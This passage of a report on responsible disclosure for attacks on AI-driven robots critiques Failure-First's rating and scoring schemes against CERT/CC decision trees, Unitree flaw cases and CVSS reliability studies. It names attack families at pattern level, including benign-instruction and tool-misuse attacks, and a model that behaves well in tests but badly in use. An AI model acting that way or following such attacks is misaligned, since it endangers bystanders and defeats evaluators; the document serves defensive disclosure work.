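| **Do attackers already know?** | Possibly | The idea is obvious, but the timing of the press is not | Probably few do |
| **Would they find it soon?** | Likely, if they examine the software | Yes | Less likely |
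| **Can defenders act?** | Yes, with an update | Yes, with a sensor | Partly, if a person approves each stage |
| **Who can act faster?** | The maker, if told first | An attacker already on site | Probably an attacker with a working example |
| **Asymmetry of a general warning** | Attacker-favoured before the update, defender-favoured after it | Defender-favoured | Mixed |
| **Asymmetry of full details** | Attacker-favoured until most owners have updated | Attacker-favoured | Attacker-favoured |

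SRDA gives each attack family a single asymmetry rating, so it cannot show how the last two rows differ. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the available ways to disclose a finding, because each helps different people in different ways. A single "neutral" rating for the press would hide the most useful result, which is that researchers should tell factories about the danger but keep the timing of any particular press private.

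## Assigning a disclosure tier by judgement

Once a researcher has rated an attack on severity, reproducibility, defensibility and asymmetry, SRDA offers three disclosure tiers:

- **Tier 1, high concern:** publish the pattern-level finding and withhold operational detail.
- **Tier 2, moderate concern:** publish "with defensive context".
- **Tier 3, lower concern:** publish under normal academic standards.

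Failure-First does not define "defensive context". A researcher disclosing tier 2 work presumably has to explain how to defend against the attack, but it is unclear whether they may also publish working prompts. Tier 1 adds a check by at least one outside expert before publication, but the expert only advises, and the research team makes the final decision.

The tier numbers can also confuse readers. Failure-First's later report *The Evaluator's Dilemma* reverses the order, so tier 1 means full public disclosure and tier 3 is the most restricted. A robot maker who received a finding marked "tier 1" could read it as a request for secrecy or as permission to publish everything, so researchers should write out the recommendation in words.

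### The rule implied by the ratings

Failure-First calls SRDA a framework, not a formula, and gives no rule for turning four ratings into a tier. Six of its 13 rated families show how the author's judgement worked in practice:

| Attack family | Severity | Reproducibility | Defensibility | Asymmetry | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction that is dangerous in the robot's surroundings | High | Very high | Very low | Neutral | 1 |
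| Long plan that drifts towards harm | High | Medium | Very low | Attacker-favoured | 1 |
| Misuse of the tools a model calls | High | Medium | Low | Mixed | 2 |
| Model that behaves well in tests and badly in use | High | Low | Very low | Defender-favoured | 2 |
| Ambiguous instruction that the robot misreads | Medium | High | Medium | Defender-favoured | 3 |
| Altered surroundings that mislead the robot | Medium | Low | Medium | Defender-favoured | 3 |

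A simple rule reproduces the tiers of all 13 families:

1. If severity is medium, assign tier 3.
2. If severity is high, defensibility is very low and disclosure does not favour defenders, assign tier 1.
3. If severity is high and either of the other conditions fails, assign tier 2.

Severity clearly affects which tier an attack family is in. Tool misuse is in tier 2 because its severity is high. Attacks that gradually wear down a robot's safety limits have the same reproducibility, defensibility and asymmetry ratings, but their severity is medium and they are in tier 3.

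Reproducibility, by contrast, does not change any tier assignment under this rule. It ranges from medium to very high within tier 1 and from low to high within tier 3. In its advice on designing decision trees, CERT/CC warns that analysts can spend time gathering evidence for fine distinctions that never affect the outcome. A reproducibility rating may still help a reader understand the attack, but a researcher who only needs a tier could skip it.

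However, 13 examples are too few to show that the author had this rule in mind. The model that behaves well only in tests has very low defensibility, so something else must keep it out of tier 1. Failure-First's two reasons are that disclosure would help people who design evaluations and that an attacker would have to train a model. If the second reason was decisive, reproducibility does matter, and asymmetry may be the unnecessary rating.

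SRDA's scales allow 192 combinations of ratings, and its 13 families cover only 12 of them. None of the families covers an attack that could break someone's arm, has no known defence and favours attackers. The implied rule would put such an attack in tier 3, which has no restrictions, but SRDA might well have assigned it a different tier.

### How easily a tier changes

Several tiers depend on ratings that Failure-First contradicts elsewhere or that do not follow from its own definitions. Changing one rating and applying the implied rule gives these results:

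| Attack family | Changed rating | Original tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction that is dangerous in the robot's surroundings | Defensibility rises if physical mitigations count, as SRDA's definition requires | 1 | 2 |
| Attack that transfers between kinds of robot | Defensibility rises to low, as in the project's other table | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless steps that combine into a dangerous sequence | Defensibility falls to very low, as in the project's other table | 2 | 1 |
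| Altered movement path | Severity rises to high because the robot might be holding a blade | 3 | 2 |
| Altered surroundings | Severity rises to high, as in the project's report on detectability | 3 | 2 |

The danger rating in the last row comes from Failure-First's report on the Inverse Detectability-Danger Law and describes how far a successful attack would cause irreversible physical harm. It is close to SRDA's severity, but the project rates the family high in one report and medium in the other.

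The required outside review applies only to findings that the researcher has already placed in tier 1. If a researcher underrates an attack's severity and so leaves it out of tier 1, nobody outside the team has to check the rating. It would be better for an outsider to review the ratings before the team assigns a tier, at least when changing one rating would lead to a stricter tier.

### Forcing hard-to-detect attacks into tier 1

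SRDEA, the revision that adds a rating for evaluation detectability, includes the only explicit rules for assigning tiers. Under Failure-First's proposal, high severity with very low detectability means tier 1, whatever the other ratings, and medium severity with very low detectability means at least tier 2.

These rules move only one of the original 13 families, tool misuse, from tier 2 to tier 1. It is one of four families with high severity and very low detectability, and the other three were already in tier 1. The rule for medium severity moves nothing, because none of the medium-severity families has a very low detectability rating. The revised table also includes three newer variants of the benign-instruction attack, which are in tier 1 with or without the revision.

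Even the one tier change is doubtful, because the benign share for tool misuse only equals the 40% threshold. In Failure-First's earlier tests, the graders also judged 4 of 10 responses benign for attacks that alter the robot's surroundings, but the project rated that family's detectability low. If 40% counts as very low, the surroundings family should also move, to tier 2. Otherwise, tool misuse should stay in tier 2, and the revision changes no tiers.

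Forcing these attacks into tier 1 also makes it harder to build better evaluators, because developers need examples of attacks that current evaluators miss, and a tier 1 researcher withholds those examples. The rule also conflicts with Failure-First's own recommendation to release such scenarios with a detection method, unless the scenarios go only to selected evaluators.

### Different attacks with the same abbreviation

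The mismatched abbreviations mentioned earlier also affect the tiers, because SRDEA combines SRDA's severity ratings with detectability ratings from the test data. Four families are defined differently in the two sources:

| Abbreviation | Meaning in SRDA | Meaning in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| VAP | Attacks through the audio channel | Patterns that mislead the robot's vision |
| TRA | Changes to the points a robot moves through | False or outdated information about time and sequence |
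| ASE | Harmless steps that combine into a dangerous sequence | Misuse of the range of movements a robot can make |
| LAM | Ambiguous instructions | Instructions that do not match the expected action |

SRDEA gives TRA the highest detectability rating. In the tests, the graders judged none of four responses to TRA attacks benign, but those attacks concerned time and sequence, so the tests didn't measure whether an evaluator would notice a change to an arm's path. TRA is in tier 3 in both versions, so confusing the two kinds of attack probably makes little difference to its tier.

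It could matter more for ASE, which SRDEA gives medium detectability and leaves in tier 2. SRDA uses "ASE" for attacks like Blindfold, in which every step looks harmless. A grader that checks steps one at a time would probably miss many of these attacks, and a very low detectability rating would force ASE into tier 1. But the five usable test results for ASE involved attacks such as exploiting a robot's debug mode, which leave clearer signs in the text. The medium rating that keeps Blindfold-style attacks out of tier 1 may therefore describe a different kind of attack.

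A researcher reusing these ratings should first match each family's full description across the reports and discard any rating that has no match. The tests used only written scenarios, so even a matched rating for a visual attack does not show how a robot with a camera would respond.

### Decision trees for coordinators

SSVC, the source of the injury scale discussed earlier, offers a more explicit way to decide. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions in a decision tree, and each combination of answers leads to a stated outcome. Suppliers, users and coordinators have separate trees because they make different decisions.

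CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* contains the tree for deciding whether to take on a case. The coordinator can decline a report, track it without acting, or coordinate it, which may include notifying suppliers. The tree has seven inputs:

- whether a report of the vulnerability is already public
- whether the finder has tried to contact the supplier
- whether the report is credible
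- whether one supplier or several are responsible
- whether the supplier is taking part
- how useful the exploit would be to an attacker
- whether the impact on public safety is minimal or significant

These inputs happen to allow 192 combinations, the same number as SRDA's ratings, but CERT/CC gives an outcome for every one.

CERT/CC has a separate decision tree for publication, the *Coordinator Publication Decision*. The decision depends on the supplier's progress on a fix, whether anyone has published or used an exploit, and how much a new publication would add to public information. Each of the 27 combinations of these inputs leads to either "publish" or "do not publish". The tree applies after any embargo has ended. CERT/CC's default embargo is 45 days, but it may end early if attackers start exploiting the vulnerability or details become public.

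If the coordinator's publication would be the first, the tree's outcome is always to publish, even if there is no fix and the supplier has not responded. This can be compatible with tier 1, because the tree determines whether to publish information about a vulnerability, not how much. A coordinator could satisfy both by publishing a pattern-level warning.

### One robot flaw in both trees

In May 2025, researchers contacted the robot maker Unitree about a flaw that lets a nearby attacker take complete control of several of its robots, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, records that Unitree indicated in July that a fix might take years. The researchers published the flaw on 20 September, and on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed it. The advisory warns that hijacked robots could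 endanger the lives of operators and bystanders.

If the finders had brought this flaw to CERT/CC in August, before publishing it, most of the answers would have been straightforward: the flaw was not public, the finders had contacted the supplier, the report was credible, one supplier was responsible and the safety impact was significant.

Unitree's participation is harder to classify. An active supplier responds and takes part in coordination, while an unresponsive one does neither. A company that replies but expects a fix to take years may not fit either definition.

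The exploit's usefulness to an attacker depends partly on whether the attack can be automated. CISA judged that it can't be for this flaw, according to the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). But four days earlier, CISA judged that an attack using a closely related flaw in the same robots could be automated, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). AHA! also describes how an attacker could combine this flaw with another and walk a hijacked robot towards others to take them over automatically, which supports the view that this attack can be automated too.

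Assuming that a single hijacked robot is of limited value to an attacker, the tree gives these outcomes:

| Situation | Attack cannot be automated | Attack can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| August, Unitree counts as active | Decline | Track |
| August, Unitree counts as unresponsive | Coordinate | Coordinate |
| After the finders publish | Decline | Decline |

The same flaw can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes. The most important disagreement in August is about whether Unitree counts as unresponsive, because if it does, the coordinator should act whether or not an attacker can automate the attack.

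The bottom row makes sense for a coordinator with limited staff, since Unitree and the public already know about the flaw. But the flaw may be more dangerous now that it is public, because attackers have a working exploit and owners have no fix, so a coordinator's decision to decline the case should not reassure owners.

If CERT/CC had coordinated the case and been ready to publish first, the publication tree would have recommended publishing however CERT/CC classified Unitree. After 20 September, the tree would have recommended publishing a note that added useful detail if Unitree counted as uncooperative, but not if it counted as actively working on a fix. CERT/CC also expects to publish only about cases it has chosen to coordinate, so if it had counted Unitree as active in August and declined the report, it would not have published.

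The flaw would probably fall in tier 2 under SRDA. It could lead to a fatal injury, but programmers know how to prevent this type of software flaw, so defensibility is not very low. The tier would be the same in August and October, even though the exploit became public in between, because SRDA has no separate input for what is already public or whether the maker knows. Both facts matter to a researcher deciding what to do.

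### What a fixed tree gains and loses

An explicit tree makes disagreements easier to find and settle. Two analysts who reach different outcomes for Unitree can compare their answers and see that they disagree about the company's participation. They can also see that new evidence about automation would matter only if the company counted as active. By contrast, two people who assign different SRDA tiers may not know whether they disagree about a rating or about how to combine the ratings.

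Readers can also check a decision tree for mistakes. CERT/CC writes that it declines reports that are not credible, but under its table, the coordinator tracks or even coordinates some of them. A coordinator can correct such a contradiction once someone finds it. Failure-First's conflicting defensibility ratings are harder to correct because readers do not know which rating its author used.

Some of CERT/CC's inputs are also easier to agree on because they concern present facts. CISA tells analysts to record the current state of exploitation with a date and not to predict future attacks. SRDA's asymmetry rating, by contrast, depends on a prediction about who would benefit from disclosure. However, analysts who use only present facts can't distinguish an obvious attack that nobody has tried yet from an unlikely one.

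The publication tree's biggest weakness for robots is that it ignores physical harm. If the other answers match, a flaw that could kill a worker gets the same outcome as one that could reveal a robot's battery level. The tree for taking on cases does consider safety, but it treats one major injury and several deaths alike. SRDA's outcomes are also an advantage, because researchers often need to publish a warning while withholding the details, and a yes-or-no decision does not allow for that.

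Researchers who use both systems should describe severity carefully, because SRDA requires them to assume the most dangerous plausible deployment, while CERT/CC treats an exaggerated impact as a sign that a report may not be credible. A report that an attack "could be fatal", based only on a test with foam blocks, might get less attention than a more modest one. The researcher can avoid this by naming the dangerous setting, such as a customer's site where the same arm already operates a hydraulic press.

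The two approaches can be combined. Under CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, organisations can choose their own responses but should leave the shared questions unchanged. A robotics group could therefore keep CERT/CC's questions about public reports and supplier contact, add SRDA's ratings for severity and defensibility, and use the three tiers as outcomes. It would have to assign a tier to every combination of answers, including those that Failure-First's examples leave open, and test whether different people reach the same result.

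When they don't, the group should usually choose the stricter tier and set a date to reconsider. CERT/CC points out that a publisher can always release information later but cannot take it back. Temporarily choosing tier 1 also does less harm than complete silence, because the researcher can still warn people about the danger.

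## Scoring a finding with numbers

SRDA leaves the choice of tier to the researcher's judgement. Within days of publishing it in March 2026, the project added two scores that turn similar ratings into numbers. A researcher uses the urgency score (U) to decide how soon to disclose a finding, and the D-Score to decide how much of it to release.

### The urgency score

Failure-First asks the researcher to rate five variables from 0 to 5. It defines the two ends of each scale and leaves the levels in between to the rater:

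| Variable | 0 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical consequence (C) | No physical harm | Life-threatening in a realistic deployment |
| Deployment proximity (P) | Vulnerable systems exist only in theory | Vulnerable systems are in use at scale |
| Defensive actionability (D) | No known defence | A patch is available |
| Operational detail (O) | Pattern only | A complete attack that others can repeat |
| Novelty (N) | Well known | New and not obvious |

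The formula is:

U = C × P × (1 − D/5) / (1 + O)

C × P is high when a serious danger already exists near people. The bracket lowers the score as defences improve, and dividing by 1 + O lowers it as the finding becomes more detailed. The result lies between 0 and 25 and falls into one of four bands:

| U | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Above 8 | Publish the pattern and the gap in defences immediately, without working attacks, and notify bodies such as AI safety institutes |
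| Above 4, up to 8 | Notify deployers and standards bodies, allow time for operational defences, then publish the pattern |
| Above 1, up to 4 | Publish in a peer-reviewed venue at the normal pace, leaving out operational detail |
| 1 or below | Keep an internal record, with no duty to tell anyone unless deployment changes |

One published example concerns lost safety instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long enough input can push its safety instructions out. The project rates C at 4 because a robot could lose all its safety instructions this way, and P at 3 because robots built on such models are not yet widespread. It rates D at 3 because an operator can monitor the length of the text and protect the instructions, and O at 2 because the finding is mainly statistical. The score is therefore:

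U = 4 × 3 × (1 − 3/5) / (1 + 2) = 12 × 0.4 / 3 = 1.6

This falls in the third band, so the project would publish the mechanism at the normal pace and withhold the padding that works best.

Small differences in the ratings can change that outcome. If a second rater gave D a 4, the score would be 0.8 and the finding would stay in an internal file. Moving all four original ratings one point toward urgency would give 6.0, and moving them one point away would give 0.3. Two raters who differ by at most two points on each variable could therefore produce scores that differ by a factor of 20.

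### Where the formula contradicts its own guidance

When a full patch exists, D is 5, so the bracket and the score are both zero however dangerous the flaw is. The researcher then has no duty to disclose it. But owners need to hear about a patch to install it.

This would affect many findings. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched the database in December 2026. Of its 255 robot-specific records, 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. If those fixes are complete, the formula gives all 127 a score of zero.

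The guidance on reassessing a finding also conflicts with the formula. Failure-First writes that when a new defence appears, "disclosure urgency increases" because defenders can now act on the information, but in the formula a better defence raises D and lowers U. The project's highest-scoring example is the idea that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous in other surroundings. With C at 5, P at 4, D at 1 and O at 0, it scores 16. If engineers developed a good defence and D rose to 4, the score would fall to 4, and the recommendation would change from publishing immediately to publishing at the normal academic pace.

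A new defence makes a warning more useful and also reduces the danger. A single variable cannot represent both effects, so the score would need one rating for how exposed people still are and another for how much a warning would help them.

The formula omits novelty (N). According to the guidance, the case for full disclosure becomes stronger when another group publishes the same finding, because the finding is then less novel. Lowering N from 5 to 0 for this reason does not change the score. The guidance also calls for more urgency after a real incident, but no variable records incidents.

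Another contradiction concerns working attacks. The project lists material that researchers should never disclose, such as specific prompts and attack tools, unless U is above 8 and there is a specific justification. The highest possible score depends on how detailed the finding is:

| Operational detail (O) | Highest possible U |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 5 |
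| 5 | 4.2 |

A finding that includes working prompts would have an O of 4 or 5, so it cannot qualify for the exception. Even if it could, the action for scores above 8 is to publish without working attacks.

A more practical problem is that detail lowers the score, so a team that has built working attacks would feel less pressure to warn people than a team that has only had the idea, although the same robots are at risk. In a third published example, a collection of specific attacks on VLAs has C at 5, P at 3, D at 1 and O at 4, which gives a score of 2.4 and no urgency. With O at 0, the same attacks would score 12, high enough for immediate publication of the pattern. A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring the planned warning, with O at 0, and deciding separately what to do with the details.

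Multiplying ratings also hides differences between findings. If there is no defence and no operational detail, a life-threatening weakness in a barely used system (C 5, P 1) scores 5, the same as a trivial weakness in very common robots (C 1, P 5). The Robot Report describes the same fault in failure mode and effects analysis, a risk method that automotive and robotics engineers use widely. Engineers using it multiply ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, so a catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a far milder one rated 1, 1 and 10.

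Multiplying the variables also makes most scores low. Of the 1,296 possible combinations of the four variables, 891 fall in the lowest band and only 31 in the highest. Some of the low scores make sense, since a finding with no physical consequence needs no urgent warning about robots. But a life-threatening weakness in widely used robots also falls in the lowest band if it has a good but incomplete defence (D 4) and a detailed write-up (O 4).

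### The D-Score

For the D-Score, the researcher rates a finding from 0 to 3 on four dimensions and adds the ratings. Failure-First defines every level:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Pattern only | General mechanism | Enough method for an expert to repeat it | Prompts and parameters to copy |
| Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat it from the disclosure alone | A specialist can | A competent non-specialist can | Anyone with access to the model can |
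| Target scope | No deployed systems | One model version or setup | A model family or an industry | Most systems of a kind |
| Lack of defence | A tested defence is ready to use | Partial mitigations | None tested, but the research direction is clear | None known, and the weakness is structural |

The total determines what the researcher should do:

| D-Score | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Publish patterns, statistics and general methods |
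| 4–6 | Publish the method, withhold operational detail, and share that detail with evaluators under an agreement such as an NDA |
| 7–9 | Tell vendors, standards bodies and regulators first, then publish only the pattern after a set period |
| 10–12 | Withhold the finding "in any form" and document it internally |

The scale is easier to apply than the urgency score because each level has its own description. However, the letters are easy to confuse because their meanings differ between the two. A high D means a good defence in the urgency formula but no defence in the D-Score. S stands for severity in SRDA and specificity in the D-Score.

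That change of meaning removed physical harm from the calculation. The project describes the D-Score as a simplified version of SRDA, but none of its four dimensions covers how badly someone could be hurt. Like CERT/CC's publication tree, the D-Score can therefore treat a trivial flaw and a lethal one alike. According to Modern Robotics, the group behind the flaw database judged that 81 of its 255 robot-specific records could have serious effects on physical safety, but the D-Score cannot separate those records from the rest.

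One of the project's own examples is its finding that asking a chatbot to answer in a rigid data format can weaken its safety behaviour. This finding doesn't involve robots, and the project gave it 9 points. A pattern-level warning about benign-instruction attacks also scores 9, although those attacks could kill someone.

Equal weights also let a finding that is useless to attackers score as high as a useful one, a problem Failure-First acknowledges. The project argues that no robot can be fully capable, certifiably safe and transparent in its operation at the same time. This claim gets 0 for both specificity and reproducibility, because it describes no attack, and 3 for both target scope and lack of defence. A total of 6 means restricted disclosure, but the project published the claim anyway because an attacker could do nothing with it. A finding that would help an attacker much more could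 also total 6, with 2 each for specificity and reproducibility and 1 each for target scope and lack of defence.

### A pattern scored as too dangerous to publish

The contradictions are clearest for benign-instruction attacks. The project scores its published description of these attacks 1 for specificity and 3 for each of the other dimensions, a total of 10. Under the table of actions, a finding with that score is too dangerous to publish in any form. But in the worked example, the project recommends withholding only the "operational details" and says the pattern can be published.

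Removing the remaining detail would lower specificity to 0, but the total would still be 9, because anyone can repeat the attack, it affects most language-driven robots and the project counts no defence against it. A score of 9 means a researcher should publish only after vendors have had time to find a fix. When no fix is known, nobody can say how long that should be.

Failure-First describes yet another procedure in an article about its own ethics, in which the project sends any structurally undefendable attack that scores 8 or more to model providers and safety institutes before publishing even the pattern. A researcher whose finding scores 10 could therefore follow the project's guidance by withholding everything, publishing the pattern now or consulting vendors first.

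The rating for defences is also doubtful. The press sensor described earlier is at least a partial mitigation, which scores 1 on the scale. With that rating, the total falls from 10 to 8, and the finding is no longer in the band for complete secrecy.

The two scores support opposite decisions here, although a missing defence raises both. It raises U because people are in danger and need a warning, and it raises the D-Score because attackers could use what they learn. Failure-First anticipates this conflict and advises quick but restricted disclosure when both scores are high. The advice is sensible, but the top band of the D-Score rules it out. If that band applied only to operational details, a researcher could publish the warning and keep those details private, as the project did.

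### Scoring two outside findings

The project has applied its scoring system only to its own work. The ratings below apply it to two findings by other researchers, to illustrate how it might work elsewhere. These ratings are unofficial, and another rater could reasonably choose different ones.

The first finding is Blindfold, an attack by Huang and colleagues in which each step looks harmless. It could kill someone if a dangerous object is involved (C 5), and robots with language-model planners are in limited use (P 3). Partial mitigations exist (D 2 in the urgency formula), but none has stopped this attack reliably, so it scores 2 for lack of defence in the D-Score. It has worked across several models and setups, so it scores 3 for target scope.

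The second is a 2026 flaw in the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid, separate from the 2025 Unitree flaw. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that security researcher Olivier Laflamme found a way to take over the computer that controls the robot's movement, starting from Bluetooth range. Part of the attack relied on a cloud service that would give a robot's key to people who did not own it. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026, and Laflamme published the research on 27 August. Modern Robotics adds that new firmware reportedly blocked the attack from 1 September, though Laflamme had not checked it.

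For the G1, C is 4 because an attacker who controls a humanoid's movement could seriously injure someone, and P is 4 because the robot is already on sale. Target scope is 1 because only one model is confirmed to be affected. For an owner, D is 1 before the cloud fix, 3 after it and 5 if the new firmware works. The matching D-Score ratings for lack of defence are 2, 1 and 0.

Each finding has two versions, a detailed one and a warning. The detailed version contains enough of the method for a specialist to repeat the attack, and it scores 3 for O, 2 for specificity and 1 for reproducibility. The warning contains only the pattern and scores 0 for all three.

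| Finding | U, detailed | U, warning | D-Score, detailed | D-Score, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfold | 2.25 | 9.0 | 8 | 5 |
| G1, before the cloud fix | 3.2 | 12.8 | 6 | 3 |
| G1, on 27 August | 1.6 | 6.4 | 5 | 2 |
| G1, if the new firmware works | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The results for Blindfold are fairly sensible when the warning and the detailed method are scored separately. Only the warning is urgent, and under the D-Score, the researchers should tell vendors before publishing. But if they also released a tool that any competent programmer could run, specificity would rise to 3, reproducibility to 2, and the D-Score to 10. They would then have to withhold the warning along with the tool. The urgency result is also fragile, because with P at 2 the warning would score 6.0 and the researchers would have to give deployers time before publishing it.

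The scores work less well for the G1. Before the cloud fix, a warning scores 12.8, so the researcher should publish the pattern immediately. An ordinary vendor would want time to write a patch first, and Unitree did close the cloud gap before Laflamme published. The formula does not distinguish a flaw that nobody has fixed yet from one that nobody can fix. A rater could raise D to 4 because the maker can easily write a patch. That would cut the score to 3.2, but the owners would be in just as much danger.

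The D-Score has the opposite fault. The detailed version scores 6 before the fix, partly because the flaw affects only one model. The action for that score is to publish the method and withhold operational detail, with no requirement to tell Unitree. Elsewhere in the same document, Failure-First writes that CERT/CC's coordinated process suits findings that score 4 to 6 and have an identifiable vendor. A researcher who read only the table of actions could miss this and publish a method for taking over a robot before the maker knew about it.

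If the new firmware works, the warning's urgency score drops to zero just when owners need to install the update. The D-Score works better at this stage because a total of 1 allows full disclosure.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives the Bluetooth flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 under version 4 and 7.5 under version 3, both rated high. These are base scores, which describe the flaw itself, so they don't change when it is fixed. They are little help in deciding when to disclose, but a robot owner who checks the record in a year will still see that the flaw was serious.

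### How far raters agree

A score is of little use if it depends mainly on who assigns it. Nobody has measured how closely scorers agree on either of these scores, and the project's documents contain one small discrepancy. The D-Score report gives 2 points to a finding that keyword filters are unreliable at recognising jailbreaks, while Failure-First's ethics article gives it 1. Both totals allow full disclosure, so the difference doesn't matter here, but at the top of the scale one point can change the outcome from coordinated disclosure to secrecy.

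The project's rule for settling disagreements would apply to very few of them. The researcher and an independent reviewer both score the finding, and they must discuss any dimension on which they differ by more than 2 points. On a scale from 0 to 3, that happens only when one chooses 0 and the other 3. Suppose the researcher gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the reviewer gives 2, 3, 3 and 2. Their totals are 2 and 10, so one would publish freely and the other would withhold everything, yet the rule does not require them to talk. Failure-First recommends using the higher score by default, which is cautious but does not show why the two disagree. A better rule would require them to discuss every 1-point difference that changes the recommended action.

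The closest evidence on reliability comes from CVSS, which is far more widely used and much better documented. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who assess vulnerabilities with CVSS version 3. They randomly split the participants into two groups, and each participant scored four vulnerabilities from written descriptions.

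The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, on which 1 means complete agreement and a value near 0 means almost none. These are some of their results:

| What the raters had to decide | Approximate split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack that runs when someone visits an infected web page needs user interaction | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Whether an attack that runs when someone clicks a malicious link needs user interaction | 76% yes | 0.25 |
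| Whether a malicious download in Google Chrome is a network or a local attack | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Whether an attack affects components beyond the vulnerable one (five cases) | 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Whether an attacker who intercepts traffic needs to be on a nearby network | 60% no, nearly 30% yes | 0.75 |

The last result looks much better than the Chrome one, although the raters were about equally divided. Finn's coefficient counts ratings that are close together as partial agreement, and "network" is one step from "adjacent network" on the CVSS scale but two steps from "local". A study of the D-Score would also have to decide how much close ratings should count as agreement.

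Wunder and colleagues chose decisions that experts had already called difficult, so agreement on CVSS as a whole is probably higher than these figures. But a robot researcher faces questions that are at least as ambiguous, such as whether an attack on language-model planners affects one class of robots (target scope 2) or most systems of a kind (3).

The team then tested whether people score the same vulnerability consistently over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the original vulnerabilities, mixed with two they had not seen before. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one vulnerability. Across all the repeated scores, 51 of 118 (43%) changed level. The 59 were volunteers, so the exact rates may not apply to everyone.

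People who had used CVSS for many years did no better than newer users at choosing the values in the official guidance. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. This suggests that detailed definitions and worked examples matter more than raters' experience, if people read them. The project is therefore more likely to get reliable scores with the D-Score, which has both, than with the urgency score, whose middle levels have no definitions.

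Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, compared raters' assessments with the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public reference source for CVSS scores. Holm and Afridi (2015) recruited 384 participants and found that 38% of their assessments had a different severity level from the NVD's. Allodi and colleagues (2020) had 73 people assess 30 vulnerabilities. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but scores varied widely in those two groups as well. Unlike the later survey, this study found that accuracy increased with work experience.

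Organisations also disagree when they score real flaws as part of their work. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared scores from the NVD with scores from organisations authorised to issue vulnerability records, such as Microsoft and Cisco. Both sides had scored 44,180 vulnerabilities. The main analysis covered 43,997 of them, and the two scores differed in 26,931 cases, or 61%.

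The organisations were also inconsistent in their own ratings. The study looked for groups of vulnerabilities that one organisation had described in identical words. Microsoft's ratings differed within 207 of 291 such groups. Some of those differences had a good reason, such as a different product or type of weakness. Among groups that also matched on product and type of weakness, the ratings still differed in 75 of 159, or 47%.

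Error explains only part of this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed NVD analysts and other organisations, one explanation was that a flaw can be less dangerous in a product with extra protection switched on by default. NVD analysts also said they may assume the worst case when a description leaves out important facts. Both are further reasons to state the setting and the defences alongside a robot's rating. The study also found improvement since 2025, so poor agreement need not be permanent.

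When security researchers' organisations disagreed with the NVD, they tended to score flaws lower, by about 1.1 points out of 10, though the gap was smaller when they had scored first. Vendors tended to score higher than the NVD, by about 1.2 points. Failure-First warns that researchers tend to underrate the risk of their own findings, and the lower scores from researchers' organisations are consistent with that. But most of these organisations were scoring flaws for a public database, not deciding whether to publish their own work.

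CVSS raters usually choose from two to four values for each question. Raters using the urgency formula choose from six, and the formula then multiplies their differences, so they probably don't agree more closely than CVSS raters do.

### What a validation study would measure

The project acknowledges most of these limits and, in its ethics article, calls the D-Score a "structured heuristic, not a measurement". It has not compared the urgency score with expert judgement. The D-Score's cut-offs rest on the author's judgement, and Failure-First writes that nobody knows whether disclosing findings with scores of 7 to 9 does more harm than disclosing those with scores of 4 to 6. The project's five worked examples match its existing practice, but it designed the score to match that practice, so the examples do not test it.

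A small first study could test reliability. Researchers could take perhaps 30 findings from the new robot-flaw database and from papers on attacks against AI models, write a one-page description of each, and give them to robot makers, security researchers and factory safety engineers. Each person would score the findings alone, and some would score them again several months later. The study should report agreement on each rating and how often two people reach the same recommended action, because a one-point difference, such as 9 versus 10, can change the action when a larger one, such as 7 versus 9, does not.

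The participants should score a warning and a detailed version of each finding separately. This would show whether they disagree about the attack itself or about how much of it the researcher plans to release. Comparing scores across professions would also help, since a factory engineer may know of a physical safeguard that a security researcher has never seen.

Testing whether the scores are right would be much harder. Researchers could score older findings using only information available at publication, then check how soon attacks followed, how many people got hurt and how quickly owners applied a fix. Robot attacks with recorded injuries are probably too rare for firm conclusions, so the study might have to use conventional software flaws instead. It would also miss findings that researchers kept secret, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had published.

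A third test would compare the scores with a plain checklist. One participant told Wunder and colleagues, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring". One group would answer the questions and add up a total, and another would answer the same questions and decide without a total. If a panel of experienced coordinators judged the checklist group's decisions just as good, researchers could keep the questions and drop the totals.

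## Notifying vendors, coordinators and people at risk

A rating helps protect people only if the finding reaches someone who can change the robot or its surroundings. The researcher identifies everyone who can act, reports to them privately and sets a deadline. If a vendor does not respond, the researcher brings in a coordinator. Finally, the researcher obtains an identifier for the flaw and publishes the finding.

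### Everyone who can act

A robot usually involves several companies, and the one responsible for a weakness may not be the one that can protect people soonest. In the example of the arm that starts a hydraulic press too early, four parties could act. The times below are rough estimates.

| Party | What it can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | Take the arm off press work, or fit a sensor | The same day, or within weeks |
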